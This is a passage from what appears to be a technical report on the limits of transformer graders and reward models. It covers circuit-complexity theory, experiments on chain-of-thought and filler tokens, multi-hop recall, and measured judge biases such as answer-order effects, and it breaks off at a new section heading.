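With its full chain of thought, the largest model was right on 62 per cent of problems with four rotations and 29 per cent with eight. When filler replaced the chain, or when the models had to answer immediately, none scored above 3 per cent at any length from 4 to 16 rotations.

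Four rotations are far too few for the circuit limit to explain this. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 13 layers for four shuffles and 21 for sixteen, at one token per shuffle, and even the smallest of these models has 36. The largest has 64, and at that depth the small models' trend would reach thousands of shuffles. But it has had no special training on the game and must look up each rotation in a long prompt.

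The controls support the same conclusion. Without a chain, the models scored at most 4 per cent on the clock and on A4 × Z5. He and colleagues had predicted almost no loss on these two tasks, and they report that the prediction failed. They had also expected little loss on a task that only requires counting marked items in a text, and counting is the basic operation of a threshold circuit. Filler lowered the largest model's accuracy on this task by 2 points with the shortest texts but by 80 points with the longest, from 97 to 17 per cent. The theorem permits success on all these tasks, so it cannot explain the failures on them and is unlikely to be the main cause of the equally early failure on A5.

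Accuracy with the chain also fell as the logs got longer. He and colleagues connect this drop to their theorem that a successful chain must contain serial work. But accuracy fell at least as fast on the clock task, from 60 per cent with four numbers to 14 per cent with eight, so the 2,048-token limit and ordinary mistakes are more likely explanations.

### Mathematics without the working

The same intervention can be applied to ordinary mathematics problems, although they have no known ceiling. He and colleagues let four open reasoning models, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, work through MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. They then replaced the working with filler and forced an immediate answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points. The models still solved 13 to 33 per cent of the problems without their working, and the largest model solved the most. On the 2024 and 2025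 editions of AIME, a harder competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell by 82 and 69 points.

The final pass seems mostly to copy an answer that the model has already written in its working. When Qwen3-32B kept only the first half of its working on AIME 2024, it answered 33 per cent of the problems correctly, and the right answer already appeared in that half for 38 per cent of the problems. With three quarters of the working, the figures were 60 and 68 per cent. Putting the sentences in random order changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, as one would expect if the model only needs to find the sentence with the answer.

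Kurtulush compared direct answers with written reasoning in three open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, none of which reasons in hidden text. Direct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions could be at most 32 or 64 tokens long, which left little room for working. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and on MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 comes. The gain was 0 to 4.6 points on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU (57 academic and professional subjects) and ARC-Challenge (school science).

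Direct answers also got worse as problems needed more steps. For the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy in per cent was as follows:

| Estimated steps | MATH, direct | MATH, with reasoning | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5 | 88.3 | 54.2 | 97.9 |
| 2–3 | 31.0 | 88.4 | 53.8 | 94.8 |
| 4–6 | 21.7 | 85.1 | 18.0 | 91.5 |
| 7 or more | 15.4 | 82.7 | 7.1 | 92.9 |

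The last GSM8K row covers only 14 problems, and the model answered one of them correctly without reasoning. The drop from two or three steps to four to six is better supported, because those rows cover 444 and 294 problems. Accuracy with reasoning hardly falls, so the drop can't be only because longer problems are harder to understand.

Memorisation doesn't explain the gap either. Kurtulush repeated the GSM8K test with new names and numbers in the same problems, and written reasoning still added 60 to 65 points.

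The link to circuit classes is much weaker. Kurtulush used judgement to label GSM8K and MATH as P-complete and the multiple-choice tests as TC0. A GSM8K problem has between two and eight steps, and eight steps of arithmetic on short numbers fit into a circuit of fixed depth, so the P-complete label describes a general problem that GSM8K only resembles. To check the more detailed task types behind these labels, Kurtulush had another model classify individual questions. Agreement was κ = 0.293, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, against a target of 0.7 set in advance. The model's classifications matched Kurtulush's on 1.5 per cent of ARC-Challenge questions. Kurtulush argues that the broad classes still hold when the model assigns a question a different type within the same class, as it did for most ARC-Challenge questions.

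The small gains on multiple-choice tests are also hard to interpret. Direct answers were already right up to 95 per cent of the time. The models had also probably seen many of the questions in training, so they could have remembered the answers even to questions that would otherwise take many steps of reasoning.

The results for HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, are even less reliable. Kurtulush placed it in a class between the other two, but the second model classified most of its questions as the same type as GSM8K and MATH. Written reasoning raised the largest model's score by 23 points and lowered the smallest model's by 29. The breakdown by depth implies that the largest model solved about 16 per cent of the tasks directly, which contradicts the 62 per cent given in the main results.

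### Following a chain of links

Benchmarks mix many kinds of difficulty, but *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a task that isolates the number of steps. Several paths of equal length lead out from a central point, and the model must name the first stop on the path that ends at a given target. All the paths look alike from the centre, so the model has to trace the links to do better than guessing.

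The researchers trained each model except GPT-5.4 on paths of one length, with the correct first stop as the only target. A small eight-layer transformer learned paths of three links but not four. Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, learned paths of five. GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not train, reached seven when the prompt included worked examples. A model passed if it did detectably better than guessing for at least one number of paths, so these figures are generous.

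The failures were abrupt, and models trained on six links never did better than guessing, even with only two paths and 13 points in total. But the best models trained on shorter paths handled up to eight links in testing, so models could carry out a calculation that training on the longer paths had failed to teach.

Xu and colleagues therefore blame the training signal rather than the architecture. They cite earlier work by Saparov and colleagues, in which small transformers followed at least 15 links after training on a mixture of short and long paths. A model that joined neighbouring links into longer ones would need only three rounds to follow eight links. When Xu and colleagues taught models to write out each link, the models solved paths of 20 links after 20 training updates.

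This suggests that a grader trained on verdicts alone may struggle to learn checks with many dependent steps. If a check needs six such steps and a partial attempt scores no better than a guess, training doesn't reward getting the first five right. Mixing easy and hard items would probably help, since Saparov and colleagues' models could build longer calculations from shorter ones.

### Frontier models and chains of facts

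Another way to measure serial work is to ask *multi-hop* questions, which require recalling several facts in a row. "Who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year 1900 plus the atomic number of rubidium?" takes two hops, because the model must recall the atomic number before it can recall the winner.

A model may answer such questions correctly because it saw the whole combination in training. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by training models on invented facts. GPT-4o and a small Llama model could not combine two invented facts without writing out intermediate steps, but they sometimes succeeded when one fact was invented and the other was real. How a model learned a fact apparently affects whether it can use that fact in the middle of a pass.

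Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, built a set of questions from real but unrelated facts, so that remembered combinations and lucky guesses would rarely help. The models had to answer immediately:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance with four hops. Reasoning can't be turned off in Gemini 3 Pro, so Greenblatt counted any response that contained reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some reasoning went undetected.

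The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro include a boost from filler. Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46 to 60 per cent on two-hop questions and from 18 to 34 per cent on three-hop questions. Filler gives a model more positions to compute in but no more layers, so the improvement suggests that a shortage of layers was not the only obstacle. Repeating the question worked about as well, and either method would be easy to add to a one-pass grader's prompt.

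Accuracy also depends on where the facts are stored. Greenblatt gave Claude Opus 4.5 a table for each hop, so that it only had to match entries in the prompt. When the question and tables were repeated, it answered all the two-hop and three-hop questions correctly and more than 75 per cent of the four-hop ones. This is encouraging for graders that check a solution against material in the prompt, but less so for graders that must recall facts along the way.

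Newer models have gone further. In September 2026, Subramani compared two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor GPT-6 Astra, on 24 home-made prompts that forbade reasoning. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any of the 540 answers from each model. One series of prompts asks for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. The inventor has an airport named after him, and each version of the question identifies the airport less directly:

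| The question identifies the airport by | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| its city, Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| the capital farthest down the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| the capital farthest down the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| the same, with Ulm given as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol's at two or three. The test is informal, with 20 to 50 samples per question, and a model might sometimes guess the answer without doing every step. Neither model ever decoded a short enciphered message.

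Some of this may come from Astra's design. Forkast, a news site, reports that Astra uses *recurrent depth*, in which the model runs some of its layers repeatedly within one pass, but Raschka, who has written a technical guide to such models, still refers to "architecture rumors". Subramani suspects that looping helps because, once a model has worked out which fact it needs next, it can return to the early layers, where it retrieves facts. If the number of loops is fixed, the depth stays constant, so the circuit theorems would still apply to Astra.

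Greater depth probably doesn't explain the whole trend. According to Redwood Research's *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), the length of the longest hidden computation in open-weight models closely follows the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. Subramani understands Astra's depth to be within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, the newer models mostly make better use of depth that older ones already had, and the number of steps a grader can manage may keep rising even though its circuit class stays the same.

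### From finding answers to judging them

A simple model turns these scores into rough error rates for a grader. Suppose a one-pass grader judges a bare answer by trying to find the right one itself, and succeeds on a share q of problems. When it succeeds, its verdict is right. When it fails, it has no useful information about the claim. If half the claims are right, its accuracy is

q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2.

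The grader's accuracy is the same whether it accepts or rejects the claims it cannot resolve. If it accepts them, its false acceptance rate is 1 − q, and if it rejects them, its false rejection rate is 1 − q.

| One-pass solver | q | Grader's accuracy | False acceptance rate if it accepts unresolved claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, two hops | 0.60 | 80% | 40% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, three hops | 0.34 | 67% | 66% |
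| Qwen-2.5-32B, GSM8K, 2–3 steps | 0.54 | 77% | 46% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, GSM8K, 4–6 steps | 0.18 | 59% | 82% |

Real graders could do better than this because the claimed answer gives them information. For example, they can reject a negative number of apples without solving the problem. They could also do worse if they tend to make the same mistakes as the model whose work they grade.

The measurements suggest that showing every step makes a solution only somewhat easier to grade, even though the grader can check the steps separately and in parallel. Greenblatt also asked models to add up several unrelated facts, which they can look up independently. The models did better than on chains with the same number of facts, but by less than he expected, and accuracy still fell as the number of facts grew. A one-pass grader may therefore miss an error in a long solution even when every step is written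 out and a shallow circuit could check them all.

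## How well circuit classes predict what models get right

Sceptics also argue that graders succeed or fail because of heuristics, which circuit classes do not describe. If they are right, knowing whether a check lies inside TC0 does little to help predict whether a grader will get it right. Experiments partly support this. Models fail at many tasks inside TC0, so membership in the class does not indicate that models will be reliable. Predictions that a task is too hard have held up much better, although models often fail for reasons unrelated to the theory.

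### Seven theories and nineteen tasks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared seven theories of what a transformer can do in one forward pass. Each theory sorts tasks into easy and hard. The 19 tasks include finding the majority or the parity of a string of bits, adding binary numbers, matching brackets, looking up an entry by its position, and deciding whether a path joins two points in a network. The researchers ran three kinds of test:

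1. **Learning.** They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on inputs of one size, between 8 and 256, and tested them on new inputs of the same size.
2. **Longer inputs.** They trained transformers on sizes 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They tried 27 combinations of model size and method of encoding positions.
3. **Pretrained language models.** They gave the tasks to five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning turned off and sizes up to 128.

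Some tasks are easier to guess than others, so the researchers adjusted each accuracy a for the accuracy b of the best constant answer:

score = (a − b) / (1 − b).

A task counted as easy if a model scored at least 90 per cent at the largest size. For a yes-or-no question with evenly split answers, that score corresponds to a raw accuracy of 95 per cent. The rule was generous, because one successful training run out of many was enough.

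| Theory | What limits one pass, according to the theory | Learning | Longer inputs | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | each attention head reads a single position, and only earlier ones | 15 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 11 of 17 |
| AC0 | constant depth, no counting gates | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| TC0 | constant depth, with counting gates | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| C-RASP | can count earlier tokens but not look one up by its content | 16 of 19 | 13 of 16 | 12 of 17 |
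| MPC | a fixed number of rounds of messages between positions | 10 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 4 of 17 |
| BAPO | little information can pass from the start of the input to the end | 12 of 19 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 17 |
| Sensitivity | training fails if changing one bit usually changes the answer | 6 of 9 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 7 |
| *Calling every task hard* | | 11 of 19 | 10 of 16 | 15 of 17 |

The table lists how many predictions matched the outcome, excluding tasks to which a theory or test does not apply. The last row is a baseline calculated from the same results. TC0 does worse than this baseline in all three tests, and no theory beats the baseline on pretrained language models.

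The language-model test is somewhat harsh because the four bracket tasks and binary addition require a long answer that is correct at every position, whereas a grader gives one verdict. Without those five tasks, TC0 still correctly predicts only 4 of 12 outcomes. The newest model tested also dates from March 2026, and later ones such as GPT-6 Astra do more in one pass.

### An upper bound cannot promise success

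TC0's predictions were wrong only for tasks it predicted would be easy. There were 17 of these among the 19 tasks, and the prediction held for 8 of 17 in the learning test, 6 of 14 with longer inputs and 2 of 15 with language models. TC0 predicted that the other two, the path-finding tasks, would be hard, and models failed at both in every test.

This pattern follows from the simulation theorem, which shows that every transformer is in TC0 but not that transformers can match every TC0 circuit. "Easy" therefore means only that the theorem does not rule the task out. Altabaa and colleagues note that transformers with fixed precision provably cannot solve some problems in TC0. They also cite a conjecture in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) that the same is true with logarithmic precision, if larger threshold circuits can solve problems that smaller ones cannot.

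The other theories were also right more often when they predicted that a task would be hard. In the learning test, 34 of the 40 "hard" predictions across all seven theories were right, compared with 47 of the 83 "easy" ones. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tasks, since 11 of the 19 turned out to be hard, which favors theories that predict failure more often. AC0 scored higher than TC0 in the learning test even though it wrongly implies that transformers cannot learn to take a majority vote.

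C-RASP, a small programming language whose programs all convert into transformers, did best. Its "easy" predictions are better supported because each comes with a working set of weights, and six of the seven were right in the learning test. Its two wrong "hard" predictions were for tasks that require looking something up by content, which real attention does well but C-RASP cannot express. Sceptics would therefore go too far if they concluded that no formal theory can predict what transformers learn, since TC0 is a particularly coarse theory.

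### Whether training finds the solution

Theorists distinguish *expressivity* (whether some setting of the weights solves a task) from *learnability* (whether training finds such a setting). The circuit theorems are about expressivity, but many failures in these tests were failures of learning.

Parity is the clearest case. The small transformers could not learn to tell whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, even when the strings were eight bits long. There are only 256 such strings, and the largest training set had 65,536 examples, so each string appeared about 256 times. A model could have passed by memorising 256 answers, yet the five models trained on this set got only 49.7 to 59.1 per cent of the training examples right.

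TC0 wrongly predicts that parity is easy for models. Star-free, AC0 and C-RASP correctly predict that it is hard, but their limits apply to long inputs and cannot explain a failure on eight bits. Altabaa and colleagues use this case to warn that correctly predicting a failure does not establish its cause.

Some researchers think sensitivity theory comes closest to explaining why models get some tasks wrong. Sensitivity is the number of bits in a random input that would change the answer if flipped one at a time. For the parity of 100 bits it is always 100, while for a majority vote it averages about 8, because one vote matters only in a near tie. When sensitivity grows in proportion to the input's length, the weights that solve the task are isolated, meaning that small changes to them ruin the solution. Training rarely finds such weights because it works by small changes.

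The cup game has a similar property, because replacing any one shuffle with a different one always changes the final order. So when a trained model fails at the game, the cause could be its limited depth, the difficulty of learning such a sensitive function, or both.

A second example is closer to a grader's work. The model reads a list of links in a network and must say whether a particular link is on it, much as a grader checks whether a fact cited in a solution appears in the task. This takes one lookup. The small transformers failed when trained only on the final answer. In another version, the question came before the list, and training also included a label for each link showing whether it was the one in question. The models then solved the task at every size except 128, where the best run scored 87 per cent. Because both the input order and the training signal changed, the experiment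 does not show which mattered more. Either way, a lack of depth did not cause the original failure.

This also casts doubt on TC0's two successes. TC0 correctly predicted that the small models would fail at path-finding, but probably for the wrong reason. They failed even in networks of eight points, where no shortest path has more than seven links. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can find every connection in an undirected network if no shortest path is longer than 3^L links, so two layers are enough for paths of nine links. The proof assumes that the model receives the network as a table rather than as a list of links, but the models that failed had four layers. They had not learned to find a single link in a list, so they were unlikely to learn to follow several.

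Pretrained language models could find a link in a list, which the small models could not. But none of them reached the 90 per cent mark on two tasks that the small models learned, finding the majority of 128 bits and finding the symbol at a given position in a list of 128. Results from small transformers are therefore a poor guide to how a commercial model will do on a particular task.

The failure on majority is remarkable because a single threshold gate can compute it. A one-pass grader would face the same task if it had to say whether at least half of 128 listed tests had passed. The experiment's random bits make the task unusually hard because the number of ones is within four of 64 more than half the time. A grader would have less trouble with a list of 120 passes and 8 failures. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks at the largest size.

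### Simple checks that graders get wrong

Graders also make mistakes that they could avoid within circuit limits. Many graders compare two answers and choose the better one, and their choice should not depend on which answer comes first. A shallow circuit can guarantee this by running the grader on both orders and summing the two scores for each answer, which adds only a few levels of gates. So if a grader's verdicts depend on the order, the cause is not a lack of depth.

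Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured this dependence in 21 models used as graders. Qwen 3 8B chose the answer in one position 69 per cent of the time, although each answer appeared equally often in both. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so 62.5 per cent of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.2 per cent. These averages can hide inconsistent verdicts, because a grader may favour the first answer in some pairs and the second in others. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) counted individual reversals. When four graders had to choose between two summaries, swapping the order reversed 24 to 53 per cent of their verdicts.

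Graders seem to rely on the order of the answers when they cannot tell which is better. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four graders on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs with known correct choices. The graders were right 60 to 69 per cent of the time when the order did not affect their verdict, but only 47 to 51 per cent of the time, close to chance, when it did.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, studied graders whose verdict comes from a single pass. They asked five small open models to judge pairs of answers with a one-character verdict. On some pairs, a model left to write freely would have started with something other than a verdict. For 924 such pairs, all from Qwen3 models, they compared taking the verdict to which the model assigned the higher probability after one pass with letting the model write before giving its verdict. The model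 could write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if it had not given a verdict by then.

Swapping the answers reversed 89.7 per cent of the one-pass verdicts and 47.5 per cent of those given after written reasoning. In 827 of the 829 one-pass reversals, the model had chosen whichever answer came first. But written reasoning did little for accuracy. Both methods were close to chance on these pairs, and over all pairs their accuracy differed by less than one percentage point in seven of ten conditions. The extra serial computation reduced the bias without helping the models find the better answer, so a lack of depth probably wasn't what limited their accuracy.

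Another bias, toward longer answers, has almost disappeared. Graders strongly preferred longer answers in studies from 2023, but in the tests by Norman and colleagues, the correlation between a grader's choice and the difference in length was below 0.011 for all 21 models. A circuit class could not have predicted this improvement, since it sets the same limit for old and new transformers.

Checking written solutions to simple equations is closer to checking a proof. In *Beyond the Answer Key*, Mazdarani and Toxtli (2026) asked three open reasoning models to check solutions of equations such as 4x + 7 = 2x − 5. A standard solution subtracts 2x from both sides, then subtracts 7 and divides by 2. An unusual but valid one first doubles both sides to get 8x + 14 = 4x − 10. Each solution has only a few lines, and the arithmetic in each line is well within TC0.

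| Model | Valid standard solutions rejected | Valid unusual solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% |

Some of the unusual steps are harder to judge. Squaring both sides, for example, can introduce false solutions, so the writer has to check each candidate in the original equation. But only two of the six kinds create this problem, and they make up a third of the examples. Even if the models rejected all of those, they must also have rejected more than 60 per cent of the rest.

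Taking a majority vote over seven answers did not help much either, because the models repeatedly made the same mistake. GPT-OSS 20B rejected 81 per cent of the valid unusual solutions and Qwen3-14B rejected 82 per cent.

Training on unusual solutions changed the results without changing the architecture. After one form of this training, GPT-OSS 20B rejected only 5 per cent of valid unusual solutions. But it also accepted 43 per cent of the unusual solutions that contained a false step and still ended with the right answer, up from 28 per cent. Qwen3-14B's acceptance rate for these flawed solutions rose from 26 to 89 per cent. The training had largely made the models more willing to accept unusual solutions, rather than better at checking them.

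Reward models can depend on the form of a solution too. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that changing the answer format of mathematics problems can reduce a reward model's ranking accuracy from above 95 per cent to 73 per cent. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed the problem statement and found that the scores hardly changed. Those reward models were mostly scoring solutions on whether they looked coherent. Scoring for coherence works well when every solution addresses the problem it was given, but it would not catch a correct solution to a different problem.

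### Why a heuristic works

Sceptics could accept these results and still say that good heuristics will usually be enough. Cognitive scientists have had a similar dispute about the human mind. In many of their theories, people solve NP-hard problems, such as finding the most coherent set of beliefs. No fast method solves these problems on all inputs unless P = NP, and a common response is that people use heuristics.

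*Intractability and the use of heuristics in psychological explanations* (van Rooij, Wright and Wareham, 2010) argues that appealing to heuristics explains less than it seems to. A heuristic for a hard problem must give a wrong answer on some inputs. On those inputs, the theory of what people compute and the theory of how they compute it predict different answers, so at least one theory is wrong. If people really use the heuristic, they are solving a different and easier problem, and researchers should say what it is.

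Van Rooij and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a heuristic is right on every input that matters must describe those inputs and explain why only they occur. Once that is done, the restricted problem turns out to be easy, and the heuristic is a correct method for it. Their example is SAT, which can be solved quickly if no condition involves more than two variables. But a restriction that sounds helpful may not be enough. Finding the values that meet as many conditions as possible, for example, remains hard even with two variables per condition.

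Unless P = NP, any fast heuristic for an NP-hard problem must fail on infinitely many inputs. If it failed on only finitely many, adding a table of the right answers for those inputs would make it exact while keeping it fast.

The same argument works for one-pass graders, but it assumes TC0 ≠ NC1 instead. Suppose a grader judged all but n³ claims correctly at every length n. A table of the exceptions would add only polynomial size and constant depth, so a shallow circuit could judge every claim correctly. If the assumption holds, the grader must make more than n³ errors on shuffle logs at infinitely many lengths, and the same is true for any other fixed power of n. This bound isn't useful for estimating error rates. For n = 20, n³ is 8,000, which is a tiny share of the possible logs. The conclusion that error rates are high on long random logs comes from the separate argument about disguised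 logs.

Another of their results concerns collections of heuristics. If at least one heuristic in a collection is right on each input, a fast method for picking the right answer would make the original problem easy. In an extreme case, one grader accepts every claim and another rejects every claim. One of the two is always right, but the pair is useless without a way to know which.

The argument is weaker as a practical objection to graders, because it concerns what counts as an explanation, and a developer can use a grader without being able to explain why it works. A grader also doesn't have to be right on every input of some restricted kind. A school may be satisfied if the grader is right about 98 per cent of the student essays it receives. But unless the school knows which feature of the essays makes this accuracy possible, it cannot predict whether the grader will do as well next year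 or in another subject.

Ye and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to identify which points in a random network of 20 points were connected. The models were almost perfect on new random networks. But on networks made of two separate chains of ten points, they almost never got the whole network right, even though two layers are enough for paths of this length.

Analysis of a simplified transformer suggested why. Part of the model had learned to trace links, while another part treated two points as connected if both had many links. This shortcut usually works on random networks because well-connected points tend to belong to the same large cluster. It fails when a network has two separate clusters in which every point has many links.

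The researchers also found that some networks in the training data had encouraged the shortcut. These networks contained paths too long for the model to trace, so only the shortcut could improve its score on them. When the researchers removed them, the same two-layer design learned to trace links and succeeded on the chains. A small number of overlong paths did no harm, but when the training data left out paths near the model's limit, the model failed on paths longer than those it had seen.

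If graders learn in a similar way, training a one-pass grader on checks too deep for it could teach it shortcuts that also make it worse at checks it could have done properly. Nobody seems to have tested this on graders.

In other cases, the structure of the inputs removes the need for serial work. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) studies grid networks whose links all point toward increasing coordinates. One point can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger, so a model that has learned the coordinates can compare them without tracing a path. Transformers learned these networks more easily than sets of disconnected chains, where no such comparison works. A circuit class does not capture this difference because it describes the general problem, in which any network may occur.

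Saying that a grader's training must have found a heuristic suited to the inputs also doesn't explain why training would find one that works beyond the training data. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues discuss a similar claim about people, that evolution equipped them with good heuristics, and argue that it only moves the difficulty from the mind to evolution.

The evidence so far suggests that a grader's success often fails to carry over from one kind of task to another. The models that checked equations relied on solutions following a familiar pattern, and some reward models relied on solutions addressing the right problem. Graders' results also vary between benchmarks. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Llama 3.3 70B agreed with human preferences on 84 per cent of the pairs in MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, and ranked fifth of the 21 models. On JudgeBench, where one answer is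 objectively better, it was right 66 per cent of the time and ranked twentieth. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 were each right about 96 per cent of the time on JudgeBench and were among the top three on every benchmark. Newer graders may therefore rely on heuristics that work more widely, or may do more of the actual checking.

A grader's measured error rate is a good guide to how often it will be wrong, even if nobody can explain that rate, as long as the grader marks the same kind of answers it was tested on. This condition often fails when a model trains on the grader's verdicts, because training changes the model's answers.

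## Graders that write out their reasoning

The simulation theorem covers one forward pass. A reasoning grader runs a new pass for every token it writes, so the depth of its computation grows with the length of its chain of thought. With a long enough chain, a transformer can do any check that an ordinary computer can do in polynomial time. A reasoning grader's limits are how long the chain has to be and how many mistakes it makes while writing it.

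### Each written token adds depth

A reasoning grader can judge a shuffle log by writing down the order of the cups after every shuffle, then comparing the last order with the claimed one. Each new order depends only on the previous one and the next line of the log, so finding it takes a single lookup and a few layers. If each order takes one token, a 64-layer model that works through 1,000 shuffles runs 64,000 layers one after another.

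Within a single pass, only later layers can use a value computed at layer 40. If the model writes that value as a token, the token becomes input to the next pass, where every layer can use it.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can, by writing about T tokens, compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. The model writes the output of one gate per token. The vector that marks each position in the text also stores the type of the next gate and which two earlier values it needs. Attention fetches those values, and the feedforward network applies the gate. The circuit's depth doesn't matter because every gate gets its own pass. The construction works even with constant precision, which would keep a model that didn't write out these steps from telling an odd number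 of ones from an even number.

This construction needs a different transformer for each input length, because the wiring of the circuit is part of the model. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, removed that requirement. Their transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer writes one token for each step the machine takes. As Kolaitis and Sengupta explain, the transformer finds the machine's current place on the tape by adding up the movements recorded so far. It can then look up the last symbol written there.

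With reasoning chains of polynomial length, Merrill and Sabharwal's transformers can solve exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time. These include P-complete checks that a one-pass grader probably can't do for inputs of every length, such as finding the output of a circuit or testing a set of rules for consistency. The proof uses a slightly idealised form of attention and a small change to how the network rescales its vectors.

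These theorems are about what transformers can compute, so Li and colleagues also tested what small transformers learn by training them on the five-cup game, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation. Training on chains gives a model more correct answers to learn from than training on final results alone, which could explain any improvement. To control for this, they added a "hint" condition, in which the model had to output the intermediate results during training but couldn't read them back. Models with a chain did better than models with hints on all three tasks, especially when the models had few layers.

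Writing out the reasoning also helped with adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, a control task that a shallow circuit can do. An improvement from written reasoning therefore does not by itself show that a task needs serial work.

The tokens also have to record intermediate results. If a model writes a row of dots, every dot is known in advance, so a circuit can process them all at once and the depth stays constant. This is consistent with the experiments in which replacing the chain with filler removed most of the benefit.

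### How long the chain has to be

A very short chain adds no power in theory. If a chain contains only c × log₂ n bits, there are n^c possible chains, and a circuit can try them all in parallel, keep the one the model would have written, and output that chain's verdict. Li and colleagues used this argument to show that chains of logarithmic length keep a transformer in the same circuit class as a single pass. If TC0 ≠ NC1, a grader that is right about every shuffle log needs chains that grow faster than log n.

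A fixed token budget therefore brings the original limit back, although at a much greater depth. A 64-layer model with a budget of 32,000 tokens can run about two million layers in sequence. But it could still run out of tokens on the squaring calculation, which it apparently has to do one line at a time. If the grader needs 200 tokens per line, its budget covers 160 lines.

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, proved stronger bounds without relying on any conjecture. They studied a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads a single position. For any question that a machine with a fixed number of states can answer, this transformer either needs no chain at all or needs one that grows at least in proportion to the input's length. The cup game needs the long chain because it includes the problem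 of telling odd from even.

Their proof shows that a short chain would have to ignore part of the log:

1. Fix some of the shuffles so that they draw the attention of every head. Each value in the network then depends on only a few of the shuffles that are still free.
2. If the chain is much shorter than the log, fixing those few shuffles for every written token still leaves many others free.
3. The whole chain and the verdict are now settled. But changing one of the free shuffles changes the final order of the cups, so the verdict must be wrong for some logs.

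The same paper proves that chains must also grow at least in proportion to the input when a model finds the middle digits of a product, finds the median of a list, or decides whether a path joins two points in a network. In an experiment on strings of up to 500 bits, models learned to tell whether the number of 1s was odd or even if they wrote down at least about every third intermediate result, but not if they wrote down fewer.

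These bounds are worst-case, and the simplified attention makes them stricter than they would be for a real model. Ordinary attention can average over many positions, which lets it count, so in principle a transformer can tell whether a count is odd or even without a chain of thought. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether ordinary attention would allow much shorter chains that training could find.

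*Reasoning about Reasoning* (Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that, at any point in the text, a transformer can use only a short summary of what came before and a fixed number of individual tokens from it. Under that limit, taking a majority vote among n bits requires a chain of reasoning whose length is proportional to n. So does deciding whether two numbers in a list of n combine with the last one to make a multiple of a given number. Following k links through a lookup table requires only k tokens, however long the table is.

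A single threshold gate can compute a majority vote, so these bounds don't concern circuit depth. Altabaa and colleagues also point out that no formal result connects this communication model to real transformers. The best evidence for the model comes from experiments.

Tomlinson and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the majority problem, the number-matching problem and a path-finding problem, at sizes from 5 to 101. With reasoning turned off, accuracy quickly fell to chance. With reasoning on, accuracy was nearly perfect at every setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to problem size. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on the largest majority and matching problems, yet its accuracy on majority fell to about 75 per cent.

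The researchers then turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to reason in its answer using a fixed number of words. On matching and path-finding, 50 or 100 words recovered only part of the lost accuracy at the largest sizes, while 200 words gave nearly perfect results. On the majority problem, the model often refused to count one item at a time or jumped straight to a wrong total, so allowing enough words for a method does not guarantee that a model will use it.

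These results suggest setting a grader's token budget according to the work it checks. A budget that is large enough for a one-page calculation could be too small for a twenty-page one, and testing the grader only on short items would not reveal this.

### How errors accumulate

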